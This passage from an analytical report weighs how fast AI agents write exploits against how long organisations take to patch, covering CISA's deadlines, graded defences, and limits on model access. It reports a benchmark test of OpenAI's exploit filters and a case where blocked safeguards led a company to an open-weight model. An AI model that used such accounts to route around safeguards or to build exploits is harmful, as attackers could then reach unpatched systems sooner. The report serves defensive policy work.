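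Ezra and Zhang argue instead that writing the exploit was the bottleneck, but the PaperCut attack only partly supports this. Writing the exploits took at most four of the roughly 96 hours between disclosure and the first break-in, so even writing them instantly would have saved little time. But without agents, one person might have needed weeks to write both exploits and might never have attempted the attack.

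Exploit writing probably delays attacks on some flaws more than others. Mandiant compared two flaws from 2023. Attackers quickly exploited a simple login flaw in a WordPress payment plug-in once an exploit was available. They took much longer with a memory-corruption flaw in Fortinet's VPN software, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because they also had to get past several mitigations. If exploit writing is what delays attacks on hard flaws, agents should shorten the time to attack for memory-corruption flaws but change it little for simple web flaws. None of these statistics separate flaws by how hard they are to exploit, so they would show such a change only faintly.

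Faster patching is the least convincing explanation. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which leaves attackers plenty of targets. Even much faster patching would mainly reduce the number of victims, because the time from disclosure to attack ends with the first attack anywhere, which requires only one unpatched system or decoy. Defenders can still help by finding and fixing flaws before attackers know about them, which is why Garrity thinks access to advanced models currently helps defenders more than attackers.

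One experiment could test several of these explanations together. Researchers would pick new CVEs at random, sort them by how hard they are to exploit, and put vulnerable decoys online on the day of disclosure. They would record all traffic for a fixed period, say 180 days, and include flaws that nobody attacked in the results. They would also run an agent on the same flaws to measure how soon an exploit was possible. If agents could exploit many flaws within hours but nobody attacked the decoys for weeks, attackers would have to lack something other than exploits, or not yet be using agents to write them. If the decoys recorded attacks that never reached a catalogue, the explanation would be incomplete catalogues.

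## Exploit speed against patching speed

The danger from faster exploits depends on how long people take to install fixes. Installation takes a week or two on well-managed Windows computers and often six weeks or more elsewhere, even for flaws that attackers are known to use.

### The exposure window

A system's exposure window is the time when it is unpatched and someone has a usable attack on it. Its length is the time until the owner installs the fix minus the time until an attack is ready, both counted from when the fix becomes public. If the result is negative, the window is zero.

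Suppose a company installs a fix after 43 days. If attackers need 30 days to prepare, the company is exposed for 13 days. If an agent cuts the preparation to one day, the company is exposed for 42 days. A company that installs the fix in three days is not exposed to the slower attackers, but is exposed to the faster ones for two days.

| Time to install the fix | Window if the attack takes 30 days | Window if it takes 1 day | Window if it takes 1 hour |
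|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 13 days | 42 days | almost 43 days |
| 11 days | none | 10 days | almost 11 days |
| 3 days | none | 2 days | almost 3 days |

Most of the harm comes from the drop in exploit time from 30 days to one. A further drop to an hour lengthens any window of exposure by less than a day. Once attackers can prepare an exploit within hours, the window is nearly as long as the patching time, so even faster exploits make little difference.

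The window measures only the opportunity to attack. Attackers ignore most flaws, and records up to the summer of 2026 do not clearly show them attacking sooner. The calculation also covers only attacks that come after the fix, so it excludes zero-days.

### How long patching takes

Firefox is close to the best case for patching speed, because it downloads updates automatically and the user only has to restart it. But the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied had been public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released them. Even someone who updated on release day would have been exposed for most of that time to an attacker with an agent as fast as Mythos Preview, because there was no earlier update to install.

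Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of their devices and forces a restart on day 11. Mythos Preview's slowest Windows exploit took less than eight hours, including preparation. A computer that waited for the forced restart would therefore have been exposed for more than ten days. Microsoft can move faster for the most critical flaws, with emergency updates or patches that need no restart.

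In Verizon's annual breach report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. IT Brew's *By the numbers* confirms that this figure is for flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%.

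The 43-day median probably understates how long organisations take to fix these flaws, because it seems to leave out many that they never finished fixing. If they had completely fixed half of the flaws within 43 days, they could hardly have ended the year with only 26% fixed.

In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), the security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, reports a much shorter median of nine days from detection to closure. This figure appears to count each flaw on each machine separately. If a company patches 90 of its 100 machines within nine days and the last one on day 43, the median across its machines is nine days or less, but the company takes 43 days to finish. The longer figure matters more for security because an attacker may need only one unpatched machine.

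Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected instances in the Qualys data were still unfixed, up from 27% the year before. Abbasi attributes the increase to workload, which grew by 78% in a year to 527 million instances. But Qualys may just have been monitoring more machines, since the number of listed flaws a typical organisation had to patch rose less, from 11 to 16.

Abbasi also endorses Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light", or fixed limit, for patching that depends on human approval. Qualys sells automated patching, and its own figures do not seem to fit such a limit. The share of instances still open after four weeks fell from about 45% in the first of the four years (31 million of 68.7 million) to 27%, then rose again.

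All of these figures predate the latest AI models, as Verizon (2026) acknowledges, so they may be out of date. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 new CVE records in January 2026 and 16,949 in October. If that growth lengthens the queue of patches, AI could widen the exposure window by delaying fixes as well as by making attacks ready sooner.

### Devices that are hard to patch

Industrial controllers and medical devices are often much slower to patch. Many run continuously, so their owners can install updates only during planned maintenance. Some accept software only from the manufacturer, so the owner has to wait for its fix. Suppliers that guarantee uptime also have a reason to put off restarts. Owners of networked cameras, door controls and heating systems may not know which devices they have, according to a commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*.

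Faster exploits lengthen these devices' exposure only slightly. A controller patched a year late was already exposed for 335 days to attackers who needed 30 days to develop an exploit, and cutting that to one day raises the exposure to 364 days. The lower cost may matter more, because an attacker who would never have paid for a month of expert work on an unusual controller might spend a few hundred dollars on an agent.

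### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells US federal civilian agencies how soon they must fix each flaw. CISA (2026) gave as one reason that AI may shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. The deadlines depend on four questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out:

- Is the flaw in CISA's exploited-vulnerability catalogue?
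- Can untrusted outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Does the exploit give total control of the software, or disclose everything on the system?

The full table has 16 combinations, which reduce to five rules.

| Answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Yes to at least three questions | 3 days |
| In the catalogue, with at most one other yes | 14 days |
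| Not in the catalogue, but exposed and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue, and either only exposed or automatable but not exposed | 60 days |
| None, or total control only | next major upgrade |

If a flaw with a three-day deadline is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

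A deadline that waited for CISA to list a flaw would come too late for the first victims. The directive avoids this by giving agencies three days to fix an unlisted flaw if the system is exposed, the flaw gives total control, and exploitation can be automated. AI agents could bring more flaws under this deadline, because a flaw that only an expert could exploit becomes automatable once an agent can do the work. If the other two conditions are met, that change cuts the deadline from 14 days to three.

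Patching within three days is ambitious, given that 60% to 70% of instances of catalogued flaws are still open after a week, according to CISO Platform. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws with no patch. Agencies can ask CISA about systems that are especially hard to patch. They also often have to answer the last two questions themselves, because CISA has rated only 45.8% of CVEs on those questions, according to VulnCheck.

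The directive frees up some effort by letting agencies postpone low-risk fixes, so agencies may do better than their past performance across all catalogued flaws suggests. The deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, and it is too early to know whether agencies can meet them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory from the same date.

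Agencies that meet the deadline will still be exposed to the fastest attacks. A Marimo server patched three days after the advisory would have remained vulnerable for about two and a half days after the first recorded attack.

### How good the evidence for defences is

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences. They call the evidence strong if a defence improved security in real use, with confirmation from a second organisation or over several years, and the results do not come only from a company selling the defence. Evidence is moderate if someone other than a vendor has measured any effect on real software, and weak otherwise. One defence has strong evidence, six have moderate and eight have weak. Eight of the 15 are relevant here.

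| Defence | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android platform flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 | strong |
| Automatic updates | half of the vulnerable machines patched in 27 days, against 41 with manual updates | moderate |
| Automatic updates of software components | projects accepted 65% of the security updates; 3% broke the build | moderate |
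| Removing unneeded code | tailoring a kernel to its use removed 50% to 85% of what an attacker could target | moderate |
| Dividing software into compartments | reports of one class of Chrome bug fell from nine to two in six months | moderate |
| Isolating systems that get no patches | government advice only | weak |
| Detecting intrusions with language models | a vendor reports that 80% of alerts were correct over 120 days | weak |
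| Controlling access to AI models | identity checks are in use, with no measured effect on misuse | weak |

None of the reviewed sources tests a defence against attackers who use AI. The grades therefore reflect how well each defence works in general, and a defence that relies on attackers being slow could do worse than its grade suggests.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the typical automatically updated machine in the table is patched three days before the attack is ready, while the typical manually updated one is exposed for 11 days. If the attack takes one day, the machines are exposed for 26 and 40 days respectively. Automatic updating still patches the typical machine two weeks sooner, but not soon enough to prevent exposure to the one-day attack.

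### Releasing fixes sooner

Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. If fixes enter the public code at random times and go out with the next release, a monthly schedule leaves them public for about 15 days on average before users can install them, and a weekly schedule for three or four days. Any time spent on testing adds to these delays. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how much releasing more often helps. Even weekly releases can leave enough time for an attack, since the open-weight model in Epoch AI's study needed as little as 12 hours to attack a Firefox release.

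A vendor could also ship the update before publishing the changed source code. For the Firefox fixes, that would have removed the attackers' 19-day head start. But attackers could still compare the old and new programs once the update was out, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. Shipping the update first would also be hard for Linux, whose fixes pass through several public repositories. Lbath and colleagues list it as an open problem.

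### Having fewer flaws to patch

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory-corruption flaws, and the flaws they prevent have no exposure window, however fast attackers are. The Android figures measure memory-corruption flaws as a share of all flaws, though, so part of the fall could come from a rise in other kinds.

The strong evidence also applies only to new code. Old C and C++ code remains in use. Among bugs whose age is known, people reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. AI models can translate C into safe Rust, but so far only for programs of up to a few thousand lines.

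The flaws that agents exploit fastest, such as missing authentication and injection, take them minutes and can occur in any language, so memory-safe languages prevent few of them. These languages do prevent many of the flaws that take agents hours to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues recommend protecting code that nobody will rewrite soon with mitigations that block whole classes of exploits, though some agents in ExploitGym got past the mitigations they faced.

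### Testing which flaws an agent can exploit

Defenders could run an agent on each new patch and prioritize fixes for the flaws it can exploit. This test would have flagged the Windows flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, which Microsoft had given its lowest rating. The Windows exploit runs cost about $750 per flaw tested, which a vendor could easily afford.

A failed test is much less informative, because another model may succeed, as happened repeatedly in ExploitGym. Test results are therefore a good reason to install some fixes sooner but a poor reason to delay others. Publishing the results would help small organisations that cannot run the tests, but it would also show attackers which vulnerabilities to target. Lbath and colleagues do not list ranking fixes by test results among their defences, and nobody appears to have measured whether it prevents attacks.

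### The cost of faulty patches

Rushing patches creates risks too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which did not fully remove the flaw. Attackers can learn where the flaw is from an incomplete fix, while administrators believe they are protected. If a company installs a faulty patch on day three and the corrected one on day 30, it is exposed to a one-day attack for 29 days rather than two.

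A patch can also break working software. The 3% of component updates that broke the build are fairly harmless, because developers see the failure before release. A patch that breaks hospital equipment could do more damage than leaving the equipment unpatched for a few more days. Part of the delay in large organisations comes from updating a few machines first, which catches some of these failures.

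AI can help write fixes faster, but results so far are mixed. OpenAI reports that its partners withdrew only 0.53% of the fixes from its automated pipeline. In a benchmark study, however, a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities. None of these studies measures whether fixes get worse when people hurry, so it is unclear how much defenders can safely shorten testing.

### Limits on access to models

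AI companies can also try to slow attacks by controlling who uses their models. In ExploitGym's one direct test of OpenAI's filters, Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the benchmark's default instructions with the default filters on. The filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests to the model and never got beyond exploring the target.

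The test shows that the filters stop someone who openly asks for an exploit, but not how they would perform against a determined attacker. Strict filters can also hinder defenders. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the AI company Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because American models' safeguards had blocked its requests. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest cyber models to organisations that register (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

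Withholding a model altogether works only until someone releases a comparable one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to a defensive programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just over four months later, on 14 August. In Anthropic's own comparison on browser-engine flaws, GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that could be due to chance.

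Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. It also built in safeguards that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and it trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such measures are harder to enforce once others can download and alter a model. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers need tools like GLM-5.3 as much as large companies do.

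Other estimates of the delay are similar or somewhat longer. The UK's AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months previously. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Lbath and colleagues compared models across twelve benchmarks and estimated a delay of about eight months.

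A delay of four to eight months is much longer than a 43-day patching time. Defenders could use it to find and fix many existing flaws before attackers get a comparable model, but it does not protect them from flaws disclosed afterwards. If an organisation still takes 43 days to patch when the delay ends, attackers will have the same 42-day window to exploit a new flaw as if there had been no delay, but cutting the patching time to three days would shorten that window to two days.

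So far, some defenders have used the delay better than others. By early November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that Anthropic reported after an outside firm reviewed them, and 5% of those it sent directly. Some of the reports were probably recent or minor. Three vendors that scanned their own code shipped many times more fixes than before, presumably because they didn't have to persuade anyone else to act.
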